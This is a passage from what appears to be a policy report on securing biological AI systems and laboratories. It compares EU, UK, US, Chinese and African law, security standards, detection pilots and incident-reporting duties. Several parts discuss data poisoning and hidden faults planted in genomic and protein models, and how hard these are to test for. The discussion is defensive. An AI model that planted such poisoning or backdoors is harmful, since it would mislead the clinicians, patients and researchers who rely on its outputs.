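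NIS2 also makes an organisation's management body responsible for security. Its members must approve and oversee the security measures and take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for violations. Large organisations in the most critical sectors, including health, face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can seek to suspend such an organisation's chief executive. Smaller organisations face lower fines, and authorities normally investigate them only after signs of a problem. Many of the national laws are too new for us to know how often authorities will use these powers.

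The main omission is universities. The directive's definition of a research organisation excludes educational institutions, though member states may choose to add them. If the Illinois enzyme team worked at a European university, its robots might be covered in one member state but not another. A start-up with 20 staff would usually be outside the law, however valuable its model was. NIS2 also does not require anyone to check the entries in a public sequence database. A hospital must consider its suppliers' security, but it may have no contract with the people who maintain a free database.

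The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives human genomes further protection. It applies to organisations of any size that hold data on identifiable people, including the consumer genetics companies that usually fall outside HIPAA. It requires security appropriate to the risk and treats genetic data as especially sensitive. It also requires personal data to be accurate. If a poisoned model misread a patient's BRCA1 gene, the hospital could be holding inaccurate data even though nobody had broken into its records. But the hospital only has to take reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, and a regulator might accept that it could not have known about the error.

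### Laboratory equipment and medical devices

NIS2 applies to the organisation that uses a laboratory robot, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to its manufacturer. The Act will require manufacturers of connected hardware and software to design their products securely, keep a list of software components and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. This should help secure equipment that US device law does not cover, such as research robots, benchtop DNA synthesisers and bioreactor controllers.

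The design duties start in December 2027 and will not apply to products sold before then unless someone substantially modifies those products. A laboratory that buys a robot now should therefore write similar terms into the contract. The act also largely exempts open-source software not supplied commercially, so it probably does not cover free models such as ESM-2. Even if a model is sold, it is uncertain whether its weights count as software, because the act defines software as computer code.

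Medical devices are exempt because they have their own regulations, one for devices in general and one for diagnostic tests. Manufacturers must take account of information security when developing software and specify the protections that users need against unauthorised access. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a member state) checks compliance before sale.

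The diagnostics regulation also covers tests that a hospital makes for its own patients. The hospital does not need a notified body's approval, but it must publish a declaration about the test and ensure that the test meets the general safety requirements, including those on software security. A European hospital that builds its own gene-reading model therefore has a security duty that an American hospital may lack. In both places, the model could go into use without an outside body examining its security.

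### Medicines factories

European drug manufacturers follow the EU's GMP guide. Its Annex 11, on computerised systems, sets much the same requirements as the FDA's rules, including validation, restricted access, backups and agreements with software suppliers. The EU also requires a Qualified Person, a named professional, to certify each batch before release. This makes it easy to tell who approved a medicine, but Qualified Persons are usually trained in fields like pharmacy or chemistry and may have no way of knowing that someone has tampered with a controller.

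NIS2 adds oversight by a cybersecurity authority, which matters most for theft. If a thief copied a process model without affecting any medicine, GMP inspectors would have little reason to act, as in the United States, but the cybersecurity authority could still ask whether the company had protected its systems adequately.

In July 2025 European regulators published a much longer draft of Annex 11, with detailed requirements on patching, firewalls and security testing, and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. For tasks critical to a medicine's quality, the draft Annex 22 would allow only fixed models that always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI and models that keep learning during use from these tasks. This is clearer than the FDA's position after the Purolea case. Under the draft, a manufacturer could use a properly tested fixed model to adjust a bioreactor's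 feed, but not a model that retrained itself between batches.

### The AI Act's duties, and who escapes them

The EU's AI Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university group that trains a protein model for its own experiments therefore has no duties under the Act. A company that later builds the model into a diagnostic product probably takes on the duties that come with the product.

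The act's strongest security rule is Article 15, which covers "high-risk" systems, including AI in many medical devices. It requires measures against data poisoning, tampering with models and inputs designed to mislead them. These threats closely match the attacks researchers have tested on genomic models. The rule does not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

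Developers of general-purpose AI models have other duties. They must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model from attack. These rules therefore require the developer of a protein model to guard its weights only if the model is classified as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

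*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies this classification to EvolutionaryScale's protein model. The first question is whether ESM3 is general-purpose. The AI Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify whether many tasks within protein science are enough. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages before the articles) supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large training dataset as general, but another gives only text, audio, images and video as examples.

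The European Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Their indicative test is whether a model used more than 10²³ computing operations in training and can "generate language", whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models of weather or physical systems. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

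A general-purpose model that used more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria in an annex that mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The legislators evidently had models that handle such sequences in mind, but the Commission's language test can exclude these models before the annex's criteria are applied.

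Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 model passes the 10²³ mark. The figure they use, 1.07 × 10²⁴, actually belongs to the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters. Even if it learned from all 771 billion units of data that they mention, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a fifteenth of the mark, so the version anyone can download would probably fail both parts of the Commission's test. The largest version, which customers use through an API, fails only the language part. If the Commission dropped the language requirement, the largest version would meet the test, but the downloadable version would probably still fail.

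The team would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the act and revise its guidelines to match. Neither step needs new legislation. An amendment could also let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, but it would take much longer. The team also suggests adding biological models to the EU's export controls, which cover some biotechnology items but not model weights.

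A designation would need better evidence than the paper provides. The team judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but it acknowledges that these ratings are subjective and untested. Security duties would also do little to secure the small model, because its weights are already public.

### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) proposes EU-wide rules on "biotechnology products of concern", which include dangerous synthetic DNA. The EU currently has no fully harmonised screening requirement, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. National rules can also be incomplete. France added synthetic DNA and RNA to its controls on dangerous microbes and toxins but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

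Under the proposal, a supplier would have to:

1. verify the customer's identity and record each transaction
2. assess whether the customer has a legitimate need, unless it made an equivalent check within the past five years and the new order is similar
3. refuse suspicious transactions and report them to a national contact point within 24 hours
4. keep its records for three years.

Each member state would appoint an inspection authority with power to visit suppliers and make test purchases. Fines could reach 5 percent of a supplier's worldwide turnover. Unlike the US screening policy, these duties would not depend on public funding, so a private start-up's order would get the same checks as a university's. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) wants a stricter system, modelled on the controls for chemicals used to make illegal drugs, in which only licensed customers could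 receive such products.

Most of these rules guard against misuse, but one deals with theft. Benchtop synthesisers would have to screen sequences, and any list of dangerous sequences stored on the machine would have to be encrypted and impossible for users to extract. Otherwise, anyone who bought or broke into a machine could obtain the list. The proposal would also support projects that improve biological datasets for AI training and verify where the data came from, though nobody would have to use those datasets.

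For AI models, the proposal would create an advisory group of up to 25 experts. If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a biological model outside the AI Act posed systemic risk, it would have to alert the Commission and member states, which would then take "appropriate measures". This process might eventually cover ESM3. But the proposal does not define those measures or place developers under an ongoing duty to protect their model weights.

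The Biotech Act is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the EU's background note *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026) was written for a debate among health ministers on 16 June 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive* reports that ministers agreed their position on an accompanying directive but held only a first debate on the regulation, which contains the biosecurity rules. In November the European Parliament voted to loosen rules on releasing genetically modified microbes into the environment, according to *GM microbes* (2026) by the campaign group Save Our Seeds. That vote did not concern screening or the security of AI models.

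The table shows how much of the European system applied in early December 2026.

| EU law | In force | Postponed or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Member states that missed the 2024 deadline may still be completing theirs |
| GDPR | Yes | Nothing major |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' reporting duties, since September 2026 | Secure design and updates, from 11 December 2027 |
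| Medical-device regulations | Yes | Some older diagnostic tests have until 2027–2029 to comply fully |
| GMP annexes | The 2011 Annex 11, until a revision takes effect | The revised Annex 11 and new Annex 22 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Models released before then have until August 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | No | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
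| Biotech Act | No | Still a proposal |

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before NIS2 was adopted, and its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are based on the earlier, narrower directive. In England, they cover National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts, but not private hospitals, drug factories or universities as such. The regulations also cover cloud providers that are large enough, so a company that offers a biological model online might be covered.

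The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends these regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers and impose duties on them directly. A regulator could use this power on a company whose software interprets genomes for the NHS, or on one like Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. When ransomware struck Synnovis in June 2024, the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Much of the bill depends on later regulations, so a supplier should check which duties have started.

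UK laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins must notify the government under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, and the police can require them to improve security. As in the United States, a laboratory with a valuable protein model but no listed organism falls outside this system. Drug factories follow GMP rules close to the EU's and also need a Qualified Person to release each batch. UK data protection law still largely matches the GDPR. The UK has no general AI statute that would require developers to protect biological models.

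For DNA orders, the UK relies on voluntary guidance published in October 2024. It has a wider reach than the US policy, covering all suppliers and users, including makers of benchtop machines, and not only recipients of public money. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, customers should declare orders that contain sequences of concern and explain why they need them. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order, ask for updated information every 18 months and, for some organisms, request proof that the customer may legally have the sequence.

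### China's overlapping laws

China regulates networks, data and biology separately. Under its Cybersecurity Law, an organisation grades each of its computer systems on a five-level scale by the harm an attack could cause. Systems at higher levels face outside assessments and closer police supervision. The Data Security Law requires anyone who handles "important data" to name a person and a department responsible for protecting it.

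China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for biotechnology research that the government classes as medium or high risk. It makes the head of a pathogen laboratory and the legal representative of the institution that runs it responsible for biosafety there. Separate rules restrict foreign access to Chinese genetic material and data. Exporting genome sequences from more than 500 people, for example, requires a security review.

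A Chinese hospital that trained a model on patients' genomes could therefore answer to the police for its network, to data regulators for its records and to health officials for the genomes. This leaves fewer obvious gaps in the rules, but nobody is clearly in charge of the whole system, and it is unclear under the laws whether weights trained on restricted genomes count as genetic data.

### African institutions and foreign clouds

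Laws of this kind rely on a country's authorities having legal power over the companies its laboratories use. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) finds that many African research institutions run their models and store their data on cloud platforms hosted abroad, and often buy DNA from foreign suppliers. Researchers might design a sequence in one country, have it made in another and test it in a third.

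If an intruder altered that sequence on the cloud platform, the laboratory's own government might be unable to inspect the platform or obtain its logs. The platform's security would depend on the provider's policies and the law of the provider's home country, and a small laboratory would have little power to negotiate better terms. Moving everything to local servers would be difficult. Masisi and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 10 percent of African researchers have access to high-performance computing.

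Responsibility is also divided within governments. Biosafety often belongs to an environment ministry, biosecurity to defence officials, cybersecurity to a communications ministry and AI to a technology department. Digital break-ins and laboratory accidents usually have separate reporting channels, so officials who learn that someone has tampered with a laboratory robot may not tell the biosafety authority.

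Biosafety laws in the region mostly apply once a physical organism exists. South Africa's law on genetically modified organisms has no procedure for assessing a sequence before someone makes it. Nigeria went further in 2019 by extending its biosafety agency's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology. But none of the national rules the team reviewed requires researchers to disclose that AI helped design an experiment. Data protection laws in countries such as Kenya and Ghana protect personal information without distinguishing biological sequences from other data.

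The study compares policies and published research that the team considered most relevant, and it did not test any laboratory's security, so the findings may not hold across the continent. They still suggest that each country could start by naming one office to receive both kinds of report, which would be easier than passing a new law. Meanwhile, a laboratory can keep an offline copy of its essential data and ask its cloud provider, before signing a contract, how to obtain logs after an attack.

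### The Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization

The spread of biological AI is an argument for international rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. No international body makes the developers or users of these tools responsible for security.

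The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. States must also prohibit the same conduct in their own law, as Botswana has done. The convention has no inspection system comparable to the one for chemical weapons.

Masisi and colleagues relay a distinction between "weaponization by corruption", which means using a cyber tool to create a biological weapon, and "weaponization by denial", which means depriving people of something beneficial, such as a vaccine. The convention's ban would cover the first, because the result is a biological weapon. It probably would not cover someone who shut down a vaccine factory with ransomware, because the attacker would have made no biological agent. The convention does not require the factory to secure its computers in either case.

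The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance on laboratory biosecurity and the responsible use of life sciences, but it cannot inspect or fine companies. Its International Health Regulations are binding and require states to detect and report serious public-health events, whatever the cause. A poisoned diagnostic model might come to the WHO's attention if it hid an outbreak, but the regulations would not establish who should have protected the model.

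DNA screening has no binding global rule either. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that countries need not adopt it. Coverage can differ between laws within one country. Singapore's export controls include synthetic DNA and RNA, while its domestic law on dangerous agents lists only natural pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that the requirements for selling in the American market may spread screening to other countries even without a treaty.

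### The EU, the UK and the US compared

The table leaves out contracts and shows the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Organisation | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | NIS2 for medium and large commercial research bodies; universities only if the member state adds them | Security rules for listed pathogens; guidance on DNA orders | Select agent rules for listed organisms; funding conditions and terms for restricted data |
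| Hospital | NIS2, GDPR and safety rules for tests it makes itself | 2018 regulations for NHS trusts; data protection law for all | HIPAA, for patient data |
| Medicines factory | NIS2 for medium and large companies; GMP with a Qualified Person | GMP with a Qualified Person | GMP and Part 11 |
| Developer that only trains biological models | GDPR if it holds personal data; usually no general duty to protect weights | Data protection law if it holds personal data; no general duty to protect weights | No general federal duty; limits on sending bulk human data to some countries |

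The EU leaves fewer gaps for hospitals and medicines factories. Its general law protects an organisation's systems whether or not they contain patient data or affect a batch of medicine, and makes senior managers answerable. A large European drug company would struggle to argue that nobody was responsible for its model weights. The advantage is smaller in practice, because national authorities still have to enforce the law and the AI Act's rule on data poisoning will not protect patients until 2028.

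University laboratories and small model developers face mostly different gaps in the US and the EU. A US research group's duties often depend on whether it takes federal money, while a European group's depend on its size, its country and whether it counts as an educational institution. None of these is a good measure of how much harm an attack on the group's model could do. The EU is also behind the United States on screening DNA orders, because the US has issued its screening policy and the EU's Biotech Act has not passed.

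A company that works in both the EU and the US should apply NIS2's approach to all its sites, with one inventory of systems and a named senior manager responsible for it. That would protect the weights of models trained in Boston as well as Berlin, even though only the Berlin office may have a legal duty to protect them.

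## Choosing security standards, and where none exists

Many of the laws that apply to biological AI systems require reasonable or appropriate security without specifying the measures to take. Technical standards give more detail. Most are voluntary, although NIH requires one for its controlled-access genomes. No single standard covers a whole biological AI system, so an organisation has to combine several.

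### General security standards

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a sensible place to start because it is free and suits any organisation. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These are divided into 106 "subcategories", each describing a result to achieve, such as having tested backups. A laboratory can use them as a checklist, but it has to decide for itself how to achieve each result. The framework also treats genomic data much like other sensitive data, such as payroll records.

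ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running an information security programme. An organisation decides which parts of its business the programme will cover, assesses the risks, chooses controls (specific safeguards) and can then pay an independent auditor to certify the programme. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* points out that the standard assumes dedicated staff and that keeping the certificate is expensive. Anyone relying on a supplier's certificate should ask what it covers, because a company can certify its cloud service and leave out the laboratory where its robots work.

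Neither standard includes a way to check whether biological data is correct.

### NIST's genomic guidance

NIST has one finished report on genomic security, *Cybersecurity of Genomic Data* (IR 8432), from December 2023. It describes current practices, problems and possible solutions, so it is more useful as background than as a list of controls.

The more practical document is a NIST draft, IR 8467, *Genomic Data Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks Community Profile* (Pulivarti, Wagner and colleagues, 2024). It adapts the Cybersecurity Framework and a similar NIST framework on privacy to genomic data of any kind, including data from plants and microbes. People from government, universities and industry agreed on 12 goals and ranked them, putting the origin and quality of data first because research based on untrustworthy data is flawed from the start. NIST's team then rated every subcategory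 of the two frameworks as high, moderate or "other" priority for each goal. A small company can pick the few goals that matter most to it and start with the subcategories rated high for those goals.

The ratings for integrity checks, which reveal whether someone has altered software or data, fit poorly with that ranking. Using these checks is not a high priority for any of the 12 goals. It rates moderate for three, including data quality, and "other" for nine. Pulivarti and colleagues stress that "other" does not mean low, and a broader entry on protecting stored data, including its integrity, does rate high for data quality. But a hurried laboratory that worked only from the high-rated entries could encrypt and back up its genome data without checking whether the data had changed. Such a laboratory should put integrity checks at the top of its list.

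NIST stopped taking comments on this draft in January 2025, and its project page, *Cybersecurity and Privacy of Genomic Data*, still lists no final version. The page also lists a draft threat model of a genomics laboratory that NIST wrote with HudsonAlpha and the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The threat model is a detailed worked example, though a security specialist called its 50 pages "big and maybe intimidating" in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow (Threat Model Thursday)*. In August 2025 NIST (2025) planned to reissue the threat model that year as part of a larger guide, but the project page still shows only the older draft.

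### NIST's AI guidance

NIST's security guidance for AI is also mostly unfinished. The main document it has finalised, published in March 2025, classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them. It gives a laboratory and its supplier shared terms for attacks such as data poisoning, but sets no score that a model must reach to count as resistant.

Two other projects should eventually be more specific. One adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to different uses of AI. The part closest to the Illinois team's enzyme-ranking model covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. In January 2026 that part was still an annotated outline (NIST, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). A model that generates new proteins might fit better under the planned controls for generative AI.

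The other project applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* shows that the agency is still reviewing them.

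The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records the resulting name change. Older documents keep their titles, so anyone looking for this guidance should search for both terms.

### Standards for machines and organisms

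IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for operational technology, with separate parts for the company that runs the equipment, the firm that installs it and the manufacturer. This helps settle in advance who must do what. The operator groups machines with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection between them. The operator also gives each zone a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

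A vaccine plant could put a bioreactor, its sensors and its controller in one zone, with a single monitored connection for sending batch records to the office. IEC 62443 would help the plant protect that connection, but it does not specify how large a temperature change the cells can tolerate, so engineers have to set the alarm limits from their own knowledge of the process.

ISO 35001 covers biorisk management (biosafety and biosecurity) in laboratories that handle hazardous biological materials. It addresses risk assessment, training, emergency plans and who is responsible for each. It also covers protecting sensitive information but has little technical detail on computer security, so a group that only trains protein models would gain little from it.

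The World Health Organization's laboratory guidance goes further and recommends that biosafety committees also oversee information security. The Moroccan study calls this "somewhat aspirational" because no laboratory has yet provided a working example.

### Matching standards to assets

The table is a judgement based on what each standard is meant to cover. "Empty" means that the standard offers little or nothing specific to that asset.

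| Asset | Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001 | NIST genomic profile (draft) | NIST AI guidance (mostly draft) | IEC 62443 | ISO 35001 | Missing from all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Access, backups | Origin, quality and privacy of genomic data | Poisoning | Empty | Sensitive information only | Proof that a biological dataset is unaltered and was right to begin with |
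| Model weights | Access, backups | Empty | Theft, tampering | Empty | Empty | A pass mark for resistance to poisoning |
| Sequencer | Accounts, patches | The data it produces | Empty | Network and controller, with some adaptation | Physical access, if samples are hazardous | A test that would expose deliberately altered results |
| Robot | Accounts, patches | Empty | Only a model that directs it | Network and controller, with some adaptation | Safe handling, if samples are hazardous | Laboratory procedures designed to withstand sabotage |
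| Bioreactor | Accounts, backups | Empty | Only a model that directs it | The best fit | Containment, if organisms are hazardous | Safe limits for a particular process |
| DNA order | Account and supplier security | Protection of the sequence file | Empty | Empty | Choice of supplier, transport | Proof that the DNA delivered matches the design |

Most organisations can use the Cybersecurity Framework as their main list, adding IEC 62443 for machines and the genomic profile for sequence data. NIST's AI drafts are useful for ideas, but contracts should not require compliance with them because they may change. ISO/IEC 27001 certification is worth paying for mainly when customers demand it.

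The gap for datasets is hard to close. The misclassified *Gemmiger* entry would have passed a hash check, because it was wrong when the database published it. Curators also change entries for good reasons. A useful standard would therefore need signed submissions, a permanent history of changes and, for important entries, a link to the original measurement.

Testing for poisoning is even harder. The University of Texas team could trigger its hidden faults because it had planted them, but a developer would not know which stretch of DNA to try. A standard could require developers to test for many known kinds of attack, but passing would not prove that a model had not been poisoned.

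Researchers have begun to fill a similar gap in synthesis screening. At CyberBio26, a team from the University of Washington and Georgetown University presented a test that uses disguised versions of dangerous sequences. One screening program detected 42 percent of them and another 10 percent. These figures do not predict performance on ordinary orders, because the team chose sequences meant to evade detection. Developers can rerun the test after each update to see whether their software has improved. No standard test of this kind exists yet for poisoned protein models.

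### A checkable requirement for a protein-design model

Suppose a university group has trained a private protein-design model on its own unpublished measurements. The Cybersecurity Framework includes the control "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected." Nobody can check whether the group meets this control until the group names the data, decides what counts as protection and chooses a test.

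The data here is the file of weights for the version in use. The group might write these requirements:

| Part of the control | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only four named people can copy the weights, and each needs a hardware key | Someone without permission tries to copy the file. The attempt must fail and appear in the log |
| Integrity | Before loading the model, the server recalculates the file's hash and stops if it differs from the approved one | Staff alter one character in a test copy. The server must refuse to load it |
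| Availability | The group can restore the model from an offline copy within one working day | Staff restore it twice a year and record how long it takes |

The group should also name one person to run the tests and report failures. As with a published model, the approved hash should be kept on a separate system, preferably one with a different administrator.

These requirements protect the weights only after the group has approved them. To reduce the risk of poisoning before approval, the group can record the source, version and hash of every training dataset. It can also keep a private set of proteins whose activity it has measured but never used in training, and reject any new version of the model that predicts their activity much less accurately than the last one. Like a hospital's private test cases, this test could miss a hidden fault.

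The group should therefore record resistance to poisoning as an unmet requirement and test important designs in the laboratory before relying on them. If it later publishes the weights, it can drop the confidentiality requirement but should keep the integrity requirement.

### The HudsonAlpha detection pilot

*From Indicators to Insight* (Frick, 2026) describes the 90-day trial at HudsonAlpha, which tested the framework's "detect" function in a working genomics institute. Security software often raises an alert for each suspicious event, which can overwhelm staff with false alarms. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Frick works, instead looked for combinations of actions that together suggest an attack. A hypothetical example is an unusual login followed by a search through genome folders and a large transfer of data out of the building.

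The system ignored tens of thousands of harmless actions and hundreds of partial matches, according to CyberBio26's programme. In both test scenarios, theft and tampering, it raised an alert within five minutes of the last action in the pattern. Frick says finding such patterns by hand can take weeks. The system worked with the institute's existing security tools and did not disrupt research.

The 90-day trial had no false alarms, but it cannot rule out a rate slightly below one a month. If false alarms occurred at random about once a month, a trial of that length would still have none about 5 percent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Frick does not report how many test attacks were run or missed, so the detection rate is unknown. Waiting for a complete pattern reduces false alarms, but an attacker who skips a step might go unnoticed. Because the five minutes begin at the last action, a thief could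 already have the data when the alert arrives.

Even so, the pilot suggests that a genomics institute can use a general detection method without rebuilding its network. A small laboratory with no security staff would first need someone to receive the alerts.

### Seven laboratories in Morocco

Laboratories can assess themselves with the Cyber-SLAT, a free spreadsheet in English and French. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Georgetown universities added 57 questions on cyberbiosecurity to an existing set of 201 on topics such as waste and specimens. Seven Moroccan laboratories completed it in 2025, including those of a hospital, a university and a drug company.

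The team counted a question as a problem if at least three of the seven laboratories could not answer yes. By that measure, 53 of the 57 cyberbiosecurity questions were problems (93 percent), compared with 76 of the other 201 (38 percent). No laboratory had identified the main hazards where its equipment connects to its computers, and none had a plan for responding to a cyberbiosecurity incident. On another 12 questions, only one laboratory could answer yes.

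The team classified 12 of these 14 most serious gaps as operational, meaning they concerned matters such as staff roles, training and plans. For example, six laboratories could not say that anyone on their staff was responsible for cyberbiosecurity. The team's proposed remedies were mostly ordinary too, such as appointing an official and training staff once a year. The team also suggested using MD5 checksums, which can catch accidental damage but are no longer safe against deliberate tampering, so a laboratory should use a newer type of hash such as SHA-256.

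The numbers probably overstate the problem. The team counted "not applicable" as a gap, even though a parent university might manage a laboratory's network. One of the 14 serious gaps may not be a gap, because it could be safer if a second health information system cannot reach the laboratory's records. However, laboratories did not have to provide evidence when they answered yes. The team chose the seven laboratories partly for their high-containment work or US research partners, so they do not represent Morocco as a whole.

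The main finding is still believable, because a laboratory that has a plan has little reason to deny it. The finding also affects how a laboratory should use the standards above, since buying monitoring software will achieve little if nobody has the job of reading its alerts.

### Whether biology needs its own standards

*Cyberbiosecurity in Action* argues that ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cybersecurity Framework lack controls specific to biology, such as those for the integrity of genomic databases. It proposes a new six-part framework, including specialised detection systems and simulated laboratories, that organisations would introduce over four years, but acknowledges that the framework is untested. Hudson's narrower argument, in the Sandia National Laboratories report *Digital Biosecurity Pilot Project*, is that security models for biotechnology came mostly from finance and sometimes from industrial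 control, and leave out questions such as how much an attacker must know about a process to sabotage it.

The opposing view is that ordinary controls, properly applied, would stop most attacks. Known incidents give this some support. NotPetya reached Merck without any special knowledge of vaccines, and general precautions would help against similar malware. The Moroccan laboratories mostly lacked ordinary measures, and the HudsonAlpha pilot used a general detection method. But nobody has a reliable count of attacks on biological systems, so "most" is a guess. The argument also depends heavily on laboratories applying these controls properly, and many do not apply them at all.

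Ordinary controls are weakest against corruption that enters through a permitted route, such as a false database entry from a registered user. The Ben-Gurion team's attack on PCR tests relied partly on a weakness in the laboratory procedure, which a firewall would not fix. Someone who understands the biology has to decide what a wrong result would look like and how to check for it.

That does not require a separate standard for everything. A position paper at CyberBio26, by staff of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the screening company Aclid and Ben-Gurion University, suggests borrowing the structure of existing cybersecurity tools, such as the public catalogue of software flaws, and filling it with biological threats. The proposal is mainly about misuse, but the same approach would also work for attacks. A short supplement to the Cybersecurity Framework could address the gaps in the table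 and leave passwords, patches and backups to the standards that already cover them.

NIST's genomic profile is already a supplement of this kind, but its progress has been discouragingly slow. Work began in 2022, and it is still a draft. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology calls such federal efforts "piecemeal", and the profile leaves out protein models, robots and bioreactors. A new standard would probably take at least as long to write and would give small laboratories more documents to pay for and understand. They would do better to start with the ordinary controls now and add their own biological checks where a wrong result could hurt someone.

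## Reporting an attack or a flaw: a worked case

An organisation that discovers an attack has to work out whom to tell. Separate laws set different triggers and deadlines, so the organisation may have to report one break-in to several authorities but have no duty to report a dangerous part of it to any. The case below is invented, but it applies the real rules as they stood in early December 2026.

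### The invented break-in

A US company, called the host here, stores patient records for a hospital. It also publishes a shared genomic dataset made from such records, with the identifying details removed. The dataset lists genetic changes, each labelled as harmful or harmless. In September an intruder gets in through an unknown flaw in the host's file-transfer software, copies the identifiable records of 1,200 patients and relabels some harmful changes in the shared dataset as harmless.

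In October a university trains a model on the altered dataset. The hospital's laboratory uses the model in a genetic test of its own design. A contract manufacturer listed on a US stock exchange uses the model at a factory in Germany to check human cells for harmful mutations before turning the cells into a cell therapy for a drug company.

The host notices the intrusion at 9 a.m. on a Monday, which is day 0. By noon it knows that someone copied patient records. It does not yet know that anyone altered the dataset.

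### Days 0 to 3: the break-in

No federal law gives the host a deadline in hours. The 2022 reporting act, known as CIRCIA, may set one when its final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, more than a year after the deadline Congress had set. The rule would give a covered organisation 72 hours to report an attack once it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

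The host can still report voluntarily. On CISA's reporting form, revised in November 2026, it would indicate whether the incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking staff). A company can have the information it submits protected from public disclosure.

It is unclear who in this case would have to report under the final rule. The 2024 proposal would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, universities that take part in federal student aid, and larger companies in any critical infrastructure sector. Mascellino reports that many commenters asked for a narrower scope. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). That may spare companies some duplicate reports.

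The company that made the file-transfer software has the shortest deadline in the first few days. On Tuesday the host's investigators tell it that an intruder has used the flaw. Because the company sells the software in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act gives it 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This duty began in September 2026 and covers products already on sale. The company must also warn affected users, but that warning would concern the flaw and not the dataset.

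### Days 2 to 62: the copied records

On day 2 the host tells the hospital. HIPAA's breach rule requires a contractor to do this without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The hospital then has up to 60 days from learning of the breach to write to the patients, so its deadline is day 62. If the host had waited until day 60, the patients might not have heard until day 120. However, if a contractor legally acts as the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the contractor discovers the breach. A hospital should set a much shorter deadline in its contract for the contractor to report a breach, such as 48 hours.

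Because at least 500 patients are affected, the hospital must notify HHS by the deadline for notifying the patients. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell news media there. For smaller breaches, a hospital can report to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. The 500-patient threshold applies to each hospital separately, so if the 1,200 records had come from three hospitals with 400 patients each, all three could have used the later deadline. The hospital would not need to send any of these notices if the records had been properly encrypted and the thief had not obtained the key.

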